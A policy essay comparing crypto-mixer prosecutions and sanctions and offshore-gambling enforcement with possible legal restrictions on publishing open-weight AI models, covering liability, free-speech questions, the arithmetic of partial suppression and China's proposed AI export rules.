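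The act failed to advance in the Senate in September because the vote was 50–49 in favor and it needed sixty votes. Developers had little to do with the outcome. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) describes a fight between banks and crypto companies over customers' deposits, and Democrats also objected to what they saw as a loophole for tokens that resemble shares. All these bills expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks they are more likely to write their own version than to pass this one.

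### What the prosecutions changed

Whirlpool stopped on the day of the Samourai arrests, because the authorities seized the server that arranged the mixes. Within days zkSNACKs, the company behind a rival called Wasabi Wallet, blocked American users, citing recent announcements by US authorities. It closed its own mixing server on 1 June 2024. This kind of mixing continued. Wasabi's software let users choose another server, and independent operators soon offered some. Anonymous developers copied Samourai's published code, released it under the name Ashigaru, and later brought back Whirlpool.

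The clearest evidence of deterrence is the withdrawal of Phoenix, a wallet for fast bitcoin payments that leaves the keys with the user. Its French maker, ACINQ, which prosecutors never approached, removed it from American app stores in May 2024 because the Samourai charges had made the company unsure whether the law covered wallet makers. Phoenix returned in April 2025, days after Blanche's memo. It was an ordinary payment app, not a mixer, so the prosecution kept a lawful product out of American app stores for nearly a year.

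Claims that developers have left the United States rest on weaker evidence. Industry groups cite figures from the investment firm Electric Capital, in which the American share of open-source blockchain developers fell from 25% in 2021 to 18% in 2025. But Electric Capital also found that the share had been falling since 2015, long before prosecutors charged Storm, and other countries were training more programmers. Some developers say they moved, went anonymous or dropped a privacy project, but these accounts are anecdotal, and nobody has counted the projects that people never started.

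The effect of prosecuting Tornado Cash's developers on the service cannot be separated from the effect of the sanctions, which came first. Volunteers still keep copies of the front end online.

### Who could be charged over model weights

No American law requires a licence to publish a model, so prosecutors have no equivalent of Section 1960. They would have to show that the defendant helped someone commit a particular crime or joined a conspiracy. For either, they would look at what the defendant knew, what he could still control and how he made money, the same factors that decided the mixer cases.

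| Role | Knowledge | Control after release | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains and publishes a model | Its own test results, but rarely any particular crime | None over copies; full control over its hosted service and next model | Hosted access, licence fees, investment |
| Person who alters a model and uploads it | Often clear from the change and how he describes it | Can delete his own page | Usually none; some take donations or sell access |
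| File host | Little until somebody complains | Can delete the file from its site | Subscriptions and business customers |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Can record every request | Can refuse any customer | A fee for each use |

The company that runs a model has almost as much control as Sterlingov had, so it would find it hardest to plead ignorance after a warning. The company that trained the model has less control over copies of it than Storm had over Tornado Cash's users, because most of those users came through his website. The training company usually earns more than Storm did, but it earns that money by selling access to its own service, not from downloads of the model.

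Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. Moonshot AI knows from published British and American tests that Kimi K3 can attack a simulated company network, but that doesn't mean it knows that a particular gang will use the model against a particular hospital. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out a lawsuit accusing American gunmakers of aiding traffickers who supplied Mexican cartels. The makers surely knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, but the court held that indifference to this did not amount to taking part. The case was civil, but a criminal court is unlikely to require less, so the publisher of a general-purpose model looks fairly safe under existing American law.

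An offence that depended on knowledge could also discourage companies from testing their models for dangerous abilities. The test records could later be used to convict them, and a careless competitor that ran no tests would avoid that risk. Legislators could prevent this by making the tests compulsory and punishing companies that publish a model without them. The first two parts of Section 1960 similarly punish a business for operating without a licence or registration, whether or not its customers are criminals.

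Someone who alters a model for criminals has a much weaker defence than the developer who released it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, give the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails that its maker based on GPT-J, an open model. The non-profit group EleutherAI published GPT-J in 2021 for research, earned nothing from the criminals and could not have stopped them. WormGPT's seller advertised it on hacking forums and charged for access. He is in the same position as Hill, who offered Whirlpool to a stranger with dirty coins.

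Public exposure led the seller of WormGPT to close it in August 2023, without any criminal charge. The day before, the journalist Brian Krebs had published an article identifying one of the people behind it. By 2025 other sellers were using the name for services built on newer models. At least one of those models was closed, and the sellers accessed it through its ordinary paid interface.

### Offences written for model files

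Britain has gone furthest towards making a model file itself illegal. Its Crime and Policing Bill, as the House of Commons passed it in June 2025, criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers any program or electronic information made or adapted to create such images, including model adapters.

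This wording avoids having to prove what a publisher knew about particular users. A prosecutor has to show the file's purpose, using its training images, its name or the instructions that came with it. A general image model that can produce abuse images falls outside the definition unless someone has adapted it for that purpose. Possessing the file is enough to commit the offence, so the law also applies to everyone who downloads it, whereas the mixer prosecutions did not target ordinary users. Hosts are protected if they did not know about the file and remove it promptly once they do.

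Anyone who tests whether a model can produce these images risks breaking the older law against making them. So in November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let approved companies and charities run such tests.

The approach works for abuse images because nobody has a lawful use for a file designed to produce them. A similar offence for cyberattacks would be much harder to write, because a model adapted to find weaknesses in software is useful both to attackers and to the companies they target. Hugging Face's staff needed such a model to investigate July's break-in.

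American bills on Chinese models mostly restrict government purchases, but one would have created a crime. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China. Violators would have faced the same penalties as for export violations, up to 20 years in prison. Under a plain reading, a student who downloaded DeepSeek's weights would have been importing them. The bill, which has not become law, was so broad that prosecutors could have charged only a tiny fraction of the people who broke it.

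Other proposals would threaten the publisher indirectly. Nobel and colleagues observe that governments once considered banning narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but never open-source software as a whole. They write that some AI proposals would in practice rule out publishing the most capable models. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They argue that developers of open models could not have met the safety duties the bill would have imposed on them after release.

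That somewhat overstates the case. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and made another company responsible once that company had spent $10 million fine-tuning the model. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care against harm from cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which costs almost nothing. A cautious lawyer at Meta would probably have advised against publishing the weights.

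### Are weights speech?

If the United States made publishing weights a crime, the law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Storm also raised a First Amendment defence, but Judge Failla rejected it before trial, largely because the charges concerned what the software did for its users rather than any ideas its code expressed.

The argument that publishing weights is protected speech starts with court rulings on encryption code. After the withdrawn ruling of 1999, a second appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Weights can carry ideas too. Researchers examine them to learn how a model represents facts or comes to refuse a request, and they publish altered weights so that others can check the results. In a 2011 case about pharmacies'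 prescription records, which are hardly more expressive than model weights, the Supreme Court also treated creating and sharing information as speech. A rule requiring government approval before publication would be a prior restraint, which American judges distrust more than any other restriction on speech.

Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, took the other side in a 2024 Lawfare article. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, he argued, but people don't communicate by reading weights; they run them on a computer. In his view, distributing weights therefore has no general First Amendment protection, although a particular restriction might still be unconstitutional, for instance if the government used it to suppress opinions it disliked.

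He seems right about most downloads, since the users who downloaded K3 to save money were not reading its weights. But some researchers do study weights closely, and a ban on publication would also apply to them.

Judges may not have to decide which of these descriptions is correct. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the magazine *2600* had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech, but held that the government could regulate what the program did when run. Such a law had to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and burden no more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it.

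By that standard, a law against publishing models that fail a test of whether they help people make biological weapons would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court. A ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, but mainly because the app collected data on Americans. A copy of K3 running on an American server sends no data to China, so the government would need a different reason to ban it.

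Winning the DVD case did little for the film studios. Supporters printed the program on T-shirts and posted it on hundreds of other sites. Norway prosecuted Jon Johansen, who had co-written the program and released it at 15, but two courts acquitted him.

### Companies and anonymous uploaders

The threat of prosecution deters people who have something to lose and whom the police can find. Meta and Reflection AI have American offices, directors and bank accounts, and would almost certainly obey a law against publishing a model that failed a government test. Hugging Face would probably remove more than the law required, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's code. ACINQ stopped serving American customers because prosecutors had charged somebody else.

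Moonshot's managers live in China, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. An American indictment would stop them from travelling to many countries, as Semenov's has since 2023, and might frighten foreign investors, but it would not stop the company from publishing its next model.

Many people who alter models use a pseudonym but have a Hugging Face account, a donation page and a reputation among other hobbyists. A subpoena would identify many of them, and they would be easy to deter, but most are not helping criminals. Anyone who expects trouble can upload through an anonymity network and never use the account again. The American who made sexual adapters of famous women for 4chan responded to legal risk by switching to torrents.

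Anonymity is a bigger problem for a mixer's developers than for someone who uploads a model. People have to trust a wallet with their savings every day, and Ashigaru's users must worry that its unknown developers will add a change that steals their coins. A weight file in a standard safe format holds only numbers, so opening it cannot run code that steals money. A downloader can also test the model on a few questions to see whether it does what he wants, without knowing who made it.

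## Who stops and who carries on

Deposits into Tornado Cash fell steeply under sanctions, but the Treasury's aim was to stop thieves, above all North Korean hackers, from using it. Total deposits alone can't show whether the sanctions did that. If most of the people who left were lawful users, the sanctions achieved much less than the fall in deposits suggests. The effect of measures against offshore gambling sites also depends on which users leave, as would the effect of banning an AI model.

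### Whose money left Tornado Cash

Wu and Bear write that about 70% of the money in Tornado Cash before the sanctions was not criminal, a figure they credit to *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That study repeats an estimate, which it attributes to Chainalysis, that almost 30% of deposits came from illicit sources, and the 70% is the remainder. Stolen funds were probably part of the 30%, since Chainalysis put them at 10.5% of the total, according to Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity*.

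The 70% may be too high because it includes money from any crime that nobody had yet connected to an address. It is also a share of the money, and one thief can deposit as much as thousands of ordinary users, so lawful users probably made up well over 70% of all users.

Better evidence on who left comes from another tracing company. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* puts deposits at $2.8 billion from February to July 2022 and $425 million in the same months of 2023. Illicit deposits fell by about 77%. If 30% of the 2022 money was illicit, as Chainalysis estimated, the change looks roughly like this:

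| Deposits | February–July 2022 | February–July 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | $0.84 billion | $0.19 billion | 77% |
| Everything else | $1.96 billion | $0.23 billion | 88% |
| Total | $2.80 billion | $0.43 billion | 85% |

TRM Labs also writes that the illicit share of deposits nearly doubled, but by its own percentages the share grew by about half, from 30% to 45%. Wu and Bear conclude that legitimate users fled while criminals adapted. By these figures, most of the criminal money left too, though some of it only went elsewhere.

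Wu and Bear's data show a sharper change in who was depositing. The share of depositors who had received their coins from an exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. Some of these people may have kept using the mixer but hidden their link to the exchange, because an exchange might close the account of anyone who sent coins straight to a sanctioned mixer. But fewer new users arrived, too. Cristodaro and colleagues counted more than 600 first-time depositors in a typical week on Ethereum before August 2022, and the number fell by over 90% within four weeks.

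*Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 thefts of more than $100,000 each from financial programs on Ethereum. In nine cases the victims got their money back, and in eleven the thief kept the coins without laundering them. In 47 of the other 60 (78%), the thief laundered the money mainly through Tornado Cash, despite the sanctions. In 35 of the 71 cases where the money was not returned, the thief had paid for the attack with coins from Tornado Cash.

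That study gives no equivalent figure for the years before the sanctions, so it can't show that the sanctions had no effect on thieves. It also covers only Ethereum, where Tornado Cash was the obvious choice. Its result and a 77% fall in illicit money could both be true if the few thieves who steal the most went elsewhere, and TRM Labs found that North Korea's hackers had largely stopped using Tornado Cash by 2023.

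### Where North Korea's hackers went

North Korea's hackers relied heavily on mixers before the sanctions. O'Neill (2024), in *Countering North Korean Cybercrime and Its Enablers*, reports that in 2021 they mixed more than 65% of the cryptocurrency they stole. The U.S. Treasury (2022) found that they had put over $455 million from a single theft through Tornado Cash. TRM Labs estimates that they put about $1 billion from all their thefts through Tornado Cash before Treasury sanctioned it.

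After Blender and Tornado Cash came under sanctions in 2022, the hackers moved to Sinbad, which Blender's operators had apparently set up. Elliptic, another tracing company, said Sinbad had laundered nearly $100 million for them by early 2023, according to NK News' *North Korea launders $100M in stolen crypto after sanctioned mixer rebrands*. O'Neill writes that they also put more than $60 million through Railgun within months of the sanctions on Tornado Cash. When Sinbad closed in November 2023, they tried YoMix.

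In March 2024 the hackers went back to Tornado Cash, which was still under sanctions, with more than $100 million from a theft the previous November. Liu and colleagues found that they supplied 77% of the ether deposited there on 21 March. O'Neill points out that the mixer's lower traffic made such money easier to trace. The hackers may have cared more about moving it quickly than about hiding it well.

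North Korean hackers stole almost $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Owen and També's *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (2026) describes how a network of launderers and private traders, many of them Chinese nationals, worked around the clock to move the coins. By September, all of the money had been converted to cash, according to an international sanctions-monitoring team cited in the paper. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* explains that some launderers buy stolen coins at a discount and pay in yuan or goods, so the payment never goes through a blockchain or a Western bank.

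Wu and Bear's claim that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by 2025 seems too strong. Chainalysis's head of research said in The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales* that North Korean hackers still preferred mixers and bridges to other services. The largest theft so far is also evidence against the claim. On 29 October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and US authorities blamed North Korea, which denies it. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that by late November the hackers had moved more than $600 million through THORChain, an exchange that calls itself decentralised, and $342 million through a service that mixes coins the way Samourai's Whirlpool did.

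The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses. One of its founders replied in a video that 98% of its trading was for people's own financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if they were blocked. Even if his figure is right, the other 2% can include most of the money that governments want to stop.

Each closure therefore forced the hackers to change their methods, but none stopped them for long. They have stolen about $12.8 billion since 2017, $7.4 billion of it in 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. O'Neill believes they would keep far more of what they steal if governments stopped pursuing mixers. He is probably right, since middlemen take a cut and some coins get frozen, but he doesn't estimate how much more they would keep.

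### Gamblers who stay offshore

The gamblers governments most want to protect also have the strongest reasons to use offshore sites. Many countries keep a self-exclusion register, which lets people ask every licensed site to refuse their bets. Britain's is called GamStop, and marketers for offshore casinos publish lists of sites that are "not on GamStop".

Sweden opened a national self-exclusion register for gamblers in 2019. In a survey of online gamblers soon afterwards, 38% of those who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway, most often in online casinos. The register covers all licensed online casinos, so they had presumably used unlicensed ones. The survey included few self-excluded people. Most of them did not report gambling, which suggests that the register helps many people even though offshore sites are easy to find.

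The few players who remain offshore can account for much of the money lost. The Dutch regulator estimates that in the first half of 2025, more than nine in ten online players used licensed sites, but those sites took only about half of the money that players lost. If one-tenth of players lost the other half, they lost about nine times as much on average as the rest. This ratio is rough because the regulator estimates the number of players from surveys and the amount lost largely from web traffic.

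Since October 2024, licensed Dutch gambling sites have had to check whether customers can afford to deposit more than €700 a month, or €300 for those under 24. Ordinary players rarely notice this rule, but a heavy gambler who fails the check can open an account with an offshore site the same day.

### Offering a lawful alternative

Channelling tries to make the licensed site the easier choice. A licensed site can advertise, appear in app stores and accept ordinary bank cards, and its customers can complain to a regulator if it doesn't pay. In return it pays tax, which tends to worsen the odds it offers, and must check customers' identities and whether they can afford to gamble. Players go offshore if the rules are too strict, but if the rules are too loose, the licensed site does much the same harm as an offshore one.

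Sweden's regulator estimated that licensed companies took about 85% of online gambling revenue in 2024, against a government target of 90%. Norway's figure for contested games was about 69% in 2025. Ontario's regulators found in 2024 that about 86% of online gamblers had used a licensed site. Before the province opened its market in 2022, an estimated 70% of online gambling was on unregulated sites. Much of that change came from Ontario licensing companies that already served its residents. Players could stay with the same brand, which is much easier than persuading them to switch.

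These percentages are not comparable, because some count money and others count people. A country can look like a success on one measure and a failure on the other, as the Dutch figures show.

About a third of bettors surveyed in American states with legal sports betting still used an offshore site. Some didn't know these sites were illegal. In a 2020 survey for the American Gaming Association, 55% of people who bet mostly with illegal operators believed they were betting legally. Others had practical reasons for going offshore. Most of these states don't allow online casinos, while an offshore site offers casino games and sports bets in one account. Licensed bookmakers often restrict customers who win too much, and most states set the minimum age at 21.

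Industry-funded surveys can overstate offshore gambling. They may count a person who placed one offshore bet in a year the same as someone who bets there every day, and online panels tend to attract people who gamble a lot. Licensed companies can use a high offshore figure to argue for lower taxes and looser rules, while regulators may be tempted to favor a low one because it suggests that their system works. Estimates of the money involved are more useful than either side's headline figures when they are based on several published methods.

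#### Privacy tools that exclude criminals

Cryptocurrency has its own lawful alternative in privacy tools that screen users' coins. Railgun, which overtook Tornado Cash as the busiest privacy tool on Ethereum, has checked deposits against lists of suspect addresses since May 2023. Users whose coins pass can later prove this to an exchange without revealing anything else about the payment. Privacy Pools, which opened on Ethereum in March 2025, accepts every deposit but requires users to prove, when they withdraw, that their coins came from a group that passed screening. Wu and Bear estimate that Privacy Pools handled only 5% of transactions across the three main Ethereum privacy tools in 2025, while Tornado Cash still handled 25%.

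Screening can catch only addresses that are already listed, so a thief who moves quickly may get through. Some people also test the filter with a small deposit first. Liu and colleagues found that 75% of those who made several Railgun deposits after withdrawing from Tornado Cash started this way and sent larger amounts once the first deposit succeeded. BeInCrypto reports that the international monitoring team still named Railgun in 2025 as one of North Korea's mixing routes, though the team may have been referring to money moved before screening began.

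Lawful users have to trust the companies that keep the lists. An innocent person whose address is listed by mistake loses access to the tool, and no court is involved.

#### Safer models and vetted access

The nearest AI equivalent of a licensed casino is an open-weight model that is cheap, capable and less dangerous. Most businesses that run K3 would lose little by switching to a model that contained no information about making viruses.

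Users can strip out refusal training, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at those subjects even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and filtering had little effect on their performance in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. It is also unclear how the method would work for cyberattacks, since a model that is good at programming learns much of what an attacker needs from ordinary code.

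A company that hosts a model can also offer professionals vetted access, checking who a customer is before letting her use abilities it withholds from the public. OpenAI began such a scheme for cybersecurity workers in February 2026.

Vetting has the same weakness as the Dutch deposit limit. People who fail the check, or whose accounts the company closes, have the most reason to download an open model. O'Neill expects that if honest users move to screened mixers, using an unscreened one will become a clearer warning sign. That works for mixers because their transactions appear on a public ledger, but the police would get no such signal from small models, which people can run unseen on their own computers.

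### When losing most users is enough

Suppose a ban removes 90% of a model's users. If every user does the same amount of harm, the ban removes 90% of the harm, but it removes less if the users who stay are the most harmful. For example, if 90 of 100 users do one unit of harm each and the other ten do nine units each, both groups do 90 units in total. Losing the 90 casual users then halves the harm, which is still a large benefit.

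Other harms need only one success. If *n* groups each have a chance *p* of obtaining a dangerous model, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one obtains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 20 determined groups:

| Chance for each group | Chance that at least one obtains the model | Average number that do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 10% | 88% | 2 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.2 |

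Cutting each group's chance of getting the model from 50% to 10% would be impressive, but at least one group would probably still get it. To bring that risk below one in five, enforcers would have to keep out each group 99% of the time, and no measure against gambling sites or mixers has come close to that.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 groups depended on the same file host or smuggler, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeded would be closer to 10%. But a group that gets the file can pass it on, which raises everyone else's chances.

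The 88% is also the chance that somebody has the model, which is much higher than the chance of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a group with the model has a 5% chance of carrying out a successful attack, and a group without it has none. If all 20 groups had the model, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each had only a 10% chance of obtaining it, that would fall to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or just under 10%. Partial suppression can therefore greatly reduce the risk of even rare disasters, provided that the weapon is still difficult to make with the model.

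#### Which harms are which

Fraud fits the first model well. Every scammer who gives up means fewer victims, and many scammers work for small profits and will drop a tool that becomes awkward to use. Sexual images of real people mostly fit it too, because casual users make many of them. But one persistent harasser with one copy of an AI model may be enough to harm a particular woman.

A biological weapon that could kill very large numbers of people fits the second model, in which one capable group is enough to cause the harm. Cyberattacks fit both models. The harm from extorting companies adds up across many gangs, but an attack that shut down a country's power or hospitals would need only one capable group. Theft by North Korea is closer to the second model, even though it involves thousands of transactions. The Binance theft was worth about a sixth of the country's estimated annual output,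 so laundering even a small part of it would pay for the effort.

#### What delay can do

Delay helps most when defenders use the time. Software makers can fix the flaws a new model can find, which makes the model less useful to criminals who get a copy later. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which already gives defenders some of this time. In biology, a year might be enough to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders or to stockpile protective equipment, but a dangerous recipe would still work afterwards, unlike an attack on a software flaw that has been fixed.

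If the chance of a successful attack were 10% a year until defences were ready, the chance of at least one would be 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). A ban that kept the model out of attackers' hands for the first two of those years would cut this to 27%, a reduction of about a third, even if it failed completely afterwards.

In the Binance case, time allowed token issuers and one blockchain's security council to freeze nearly $2.7 billion of the stolen coins. TRM Labs counts another $2.4 billion that the thieves held in coins with no issuer, which nobody can freeze however much time they have.

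### The cost to lawful users

By rough estimates, about $2.70 of other money left Tornado Cash for every dollar of illicit money that did. Not all of that other money was lawful, and some people found another tool. But lawful users lost most of the privacy the mixer had given them, and O'Neill says they included citizens of authoritarian countries who wanted to keep their finances private.

The pranks that reached Jimmy Fallon also hurt people who had never used the mixer. In the 48 hours after the designation, pranksters sent 12 ETH from Tornado Cash, in small amounts, to addresses that together held at least 9 million ETH. Some services, including the website of the lending program Aave, then blocked the recipients. Liu and colleagues argue that companies should look at how much of an address's money comes from a sanctioned source, instead of treating any contact as guilt.

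A ban on an AI model would harm its lawful users less if they had a good substitute. A company that uses K3 to summarise documents could switch in days and might pay a little more. Researchers who study how K3 works could not switch, because studying another model would not answer their questions. Nor could people who need a model that nobody else can restrict, as Hugging Face's staff did when they investigated July's break-in.

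## Getting the country of origin to act

A country that bans a gambling site or an AI model can act against banks, hosts and users at home. The supplier's own government can go further and withdraw the casino's licence or forbid the laboratory to publish its next model. But that government usually earns money or influence from the trade. Antigua, Curaçao and Malta have faced foreign pressure over their gambling companies, and their responses depended mostly on what each stood to lose.

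### Antigua's case against the United States

In the late 1990s Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 80,000 people, was one of the main bases for online betting. By its own figures, it had 119 licensed operators in 1999, which employed about 3,000 people and produced around a tenth of national income. By 2003 it counted 28 operators, with fewer than 500 employees in total. It blamed the decline on the United States, which had begun prosecuting people who took Americans' bets from the island.

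That year Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States had promised in a 1994 treaty to open its market in "other recreational services" without clearly excluding gambling. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the promise covered gambling and that three federal laws violated it by shutting out foreign sites.

The treaty lets a country restrict trade to protect public morals, and the judges accepted that the American laws served that purpose. But a country that relies on this exception may not discriminate arbitrarily, and the United States lost because it had not shown that it treated foreign and American companies alike. A separate law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on races online and across state lines, which foreign companies could not do.

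The United States could have complied by opening race betting to foreign companies or by stopping its own companies from offering it. It did neither, and its 2006 law blocking gambling payments expressly exempted bets allowed under the horse-racing law. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its trade commitment on gambling, and it offered larger trading partners, such as the European Union, access to other US markets in return.

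Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States said the figure should be $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million, largely because they assumed the United States would have complied by opening only race betting to Antigua. Countries normally retaliate with tariffs, but tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property up to that amount. Antigua received final permission in 2013 and discussed a website to sell American films without paying their owners, but never opened one. In 2018 it put its accumulated losses at $315 million and said the United States had offered about $2 million.

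The ruling allowed countries to ban foreign gambling, but not while exempting domestic firms. The US exemption also gave Antigua a defensible reason to keep issuing licences. An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would have the same flaw if Meta could still publish an equally capable one. MacCarthy's proposal would avoid this by putting every developer through the same tests.

China would probably get even less from the WTO than Antigua did. The WTO has had no working appeal court since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and the US government maintains that WTO panels may not review its national security measures. But China has far more ways to retaliate without a ruling, so a ban that favoured American models would hurt the United States more than the gambling dispute did.

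### Curaçao and Malta

Under Curaçao's old system, a few private companies held master licences and sold sublicences to casinos, with little supervision of either. The island is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, and it needed Dutch money when tourism stopped in 2020. The Dutch government made its loans conditional on a long list of reforms, including stricter supervision of gambling. Curaçao's parliament passed the new gambling law in December 2024. Each casino must now get its own licence from a public regulator, pay roughly €47,000 a year for it, disclose its owners and establish a presence on the island.

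Some large operators, including Stake, stayed in Curaçao, but BC.Game, another cryptocurrency casino, left. A Curaçao court had declared its operating company bankrupt in November 2024 over unpaid claims by players, and the casino kept running with a licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros off East Africa. Anjouan charges less and checks applicants less thoroughly, and lawyers dispute whether it has the authority to license gambling. Consultants now sell its licence to operators who find Curaçao too expensive.

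There is no reliable count of how many operators complied and how many moved. Even full compliance would only partly help Britain and Australia, because the new law does not require casinos to be licensed in every country where they have customers.

Malta protected its companies instead. Gambling makes up roughly a tenth of its economy. Austrian and German courts had ordered Maltese-licensed casinos to repay players' losses because the casinos had no local licence, and Malta, as a member of the European Union, would normally have to enforce those judgments. In June 2023 it passed a law, known as Bill 55, that requires its courts to refuse to enforce them if the casino acted lawfully under its Maltese licence. The companies then had little reason to move or to pay. Two years later, the European Commission opened proceedings against Malta over the law.

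Malta does yield to outside pressure when it has more at stake. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list". A listing makes foreign banks wary of a country's entire financial sector. Malta made the required changes, which concerned company ownership and tax evasion rather than gambling, and got off the list within a year.

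Curaçao and Malta both acted when refusing would have put more at risk than their gambling industries. No foreign government or institution can put that kind of pressure on China, so China will restrict open-weight models only if doing so serves its own purposes.

### China's proposed export rules

China already keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. The changes would, for example, ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to *Commerce ministry explains revision of the export catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua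 (Xie and Huang, 2026).

The announcement leaves the technical limits to an annex. According to Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 AI, biomedical and solar technologies* (2026), companies would need a licence to export models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Press accounts also mention a limit on training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by their ranking.

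Whether a company could export a model would depend on its training data as well as its size. Yuyuan Tantian's *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (2026), a commentary from an account belonging to the state broadcaster, explains that companies could not export a model trained on data the state classes as "core", whatever its size, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important" data.

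Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the reported limit, but the draft exempts anything already public. Future open releases would qualify for an automatic licence, which Xie and Huang say would be granted more or less on filing. If their description is right, the rule would give Beijing notice of a release without requiring anyone to test whether the model was dangerous.

Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through a website, an app or an API (which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers). A company would normally have to apply for a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, yet it could publish the same weights worldwide with automatic approval. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 created a similar incentive to publish. Treating publication more leniently looks more like a compromise with industry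 than a way to keep technology from rivals or criminals, since publication gives it to both. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials consulted leading companies for months and adjusted the AI entries in response.

The prohibited list could matter more. Automatic approval presumably cannot authorize the export of a technology that nobody may export. If officials decided that a general-purpose model able to write malware by itself contained prohibited technology, they could block its publication without writing a new rule.

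#### What is in force

The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the draft's licensing rules were not yet binding. Under a temporary rule that took effect on the day of the announcement, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies until the revised catalogue replaces the rule. The registration form has fields for the recipient and the destination country, but a public release has neither.

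Registration has not stopped open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's leading AI companies, had registered and completed open releases, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in Singapore's The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is not stopping these releases but is making clear that it can. That seems right, although officials hardly needed the catalogue for this, since they could have stopped any of the big releases with a telephone call.

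### Testing the thresholds

A size limit is easy to check because anyone can count the parameters in a file, but size is a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, about a third of the reported limit. A developer could also build a model just below the limit, with 1.9 trillion parameters, and train it for longer.

A compute limit selects different models. The usual estimate for the main stage of training is

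training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

Like K3, many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so their compute is low for their size. Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model divided into experts | 2.8 trillion | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
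| Smaller model that uses all its parameters | 600 billion | 600 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

A limit of 2 trillion parameters covers only the larger model, and a limit of 10²⁶ operations covers only the smaller one. Later training adds to both models' operation counts, but often not enough to change which models are covered.

A limit of 10²⁶ could therefore miss a very capable model that uses few of its parameters for each token. It would also be harder to check than a size limit. The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so a government would have to rely on the developer's figures or on outside estimates. If an estimate were wrong, a model could be wrongly placed above or below the limit.

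Lowering the limit helps only for a while, because training methods keep improving. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a limit that would include both models in the table. But if developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Keeping up with more efficient training would therefore mean tightening the rules. China's commerce ministry has promised to adjust its catalogue as technology advances, according to CCTV News' *Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on the export catalogue* (2026), but the adjustment it describes is the removal of outdated technologies, which would loosen the rules.

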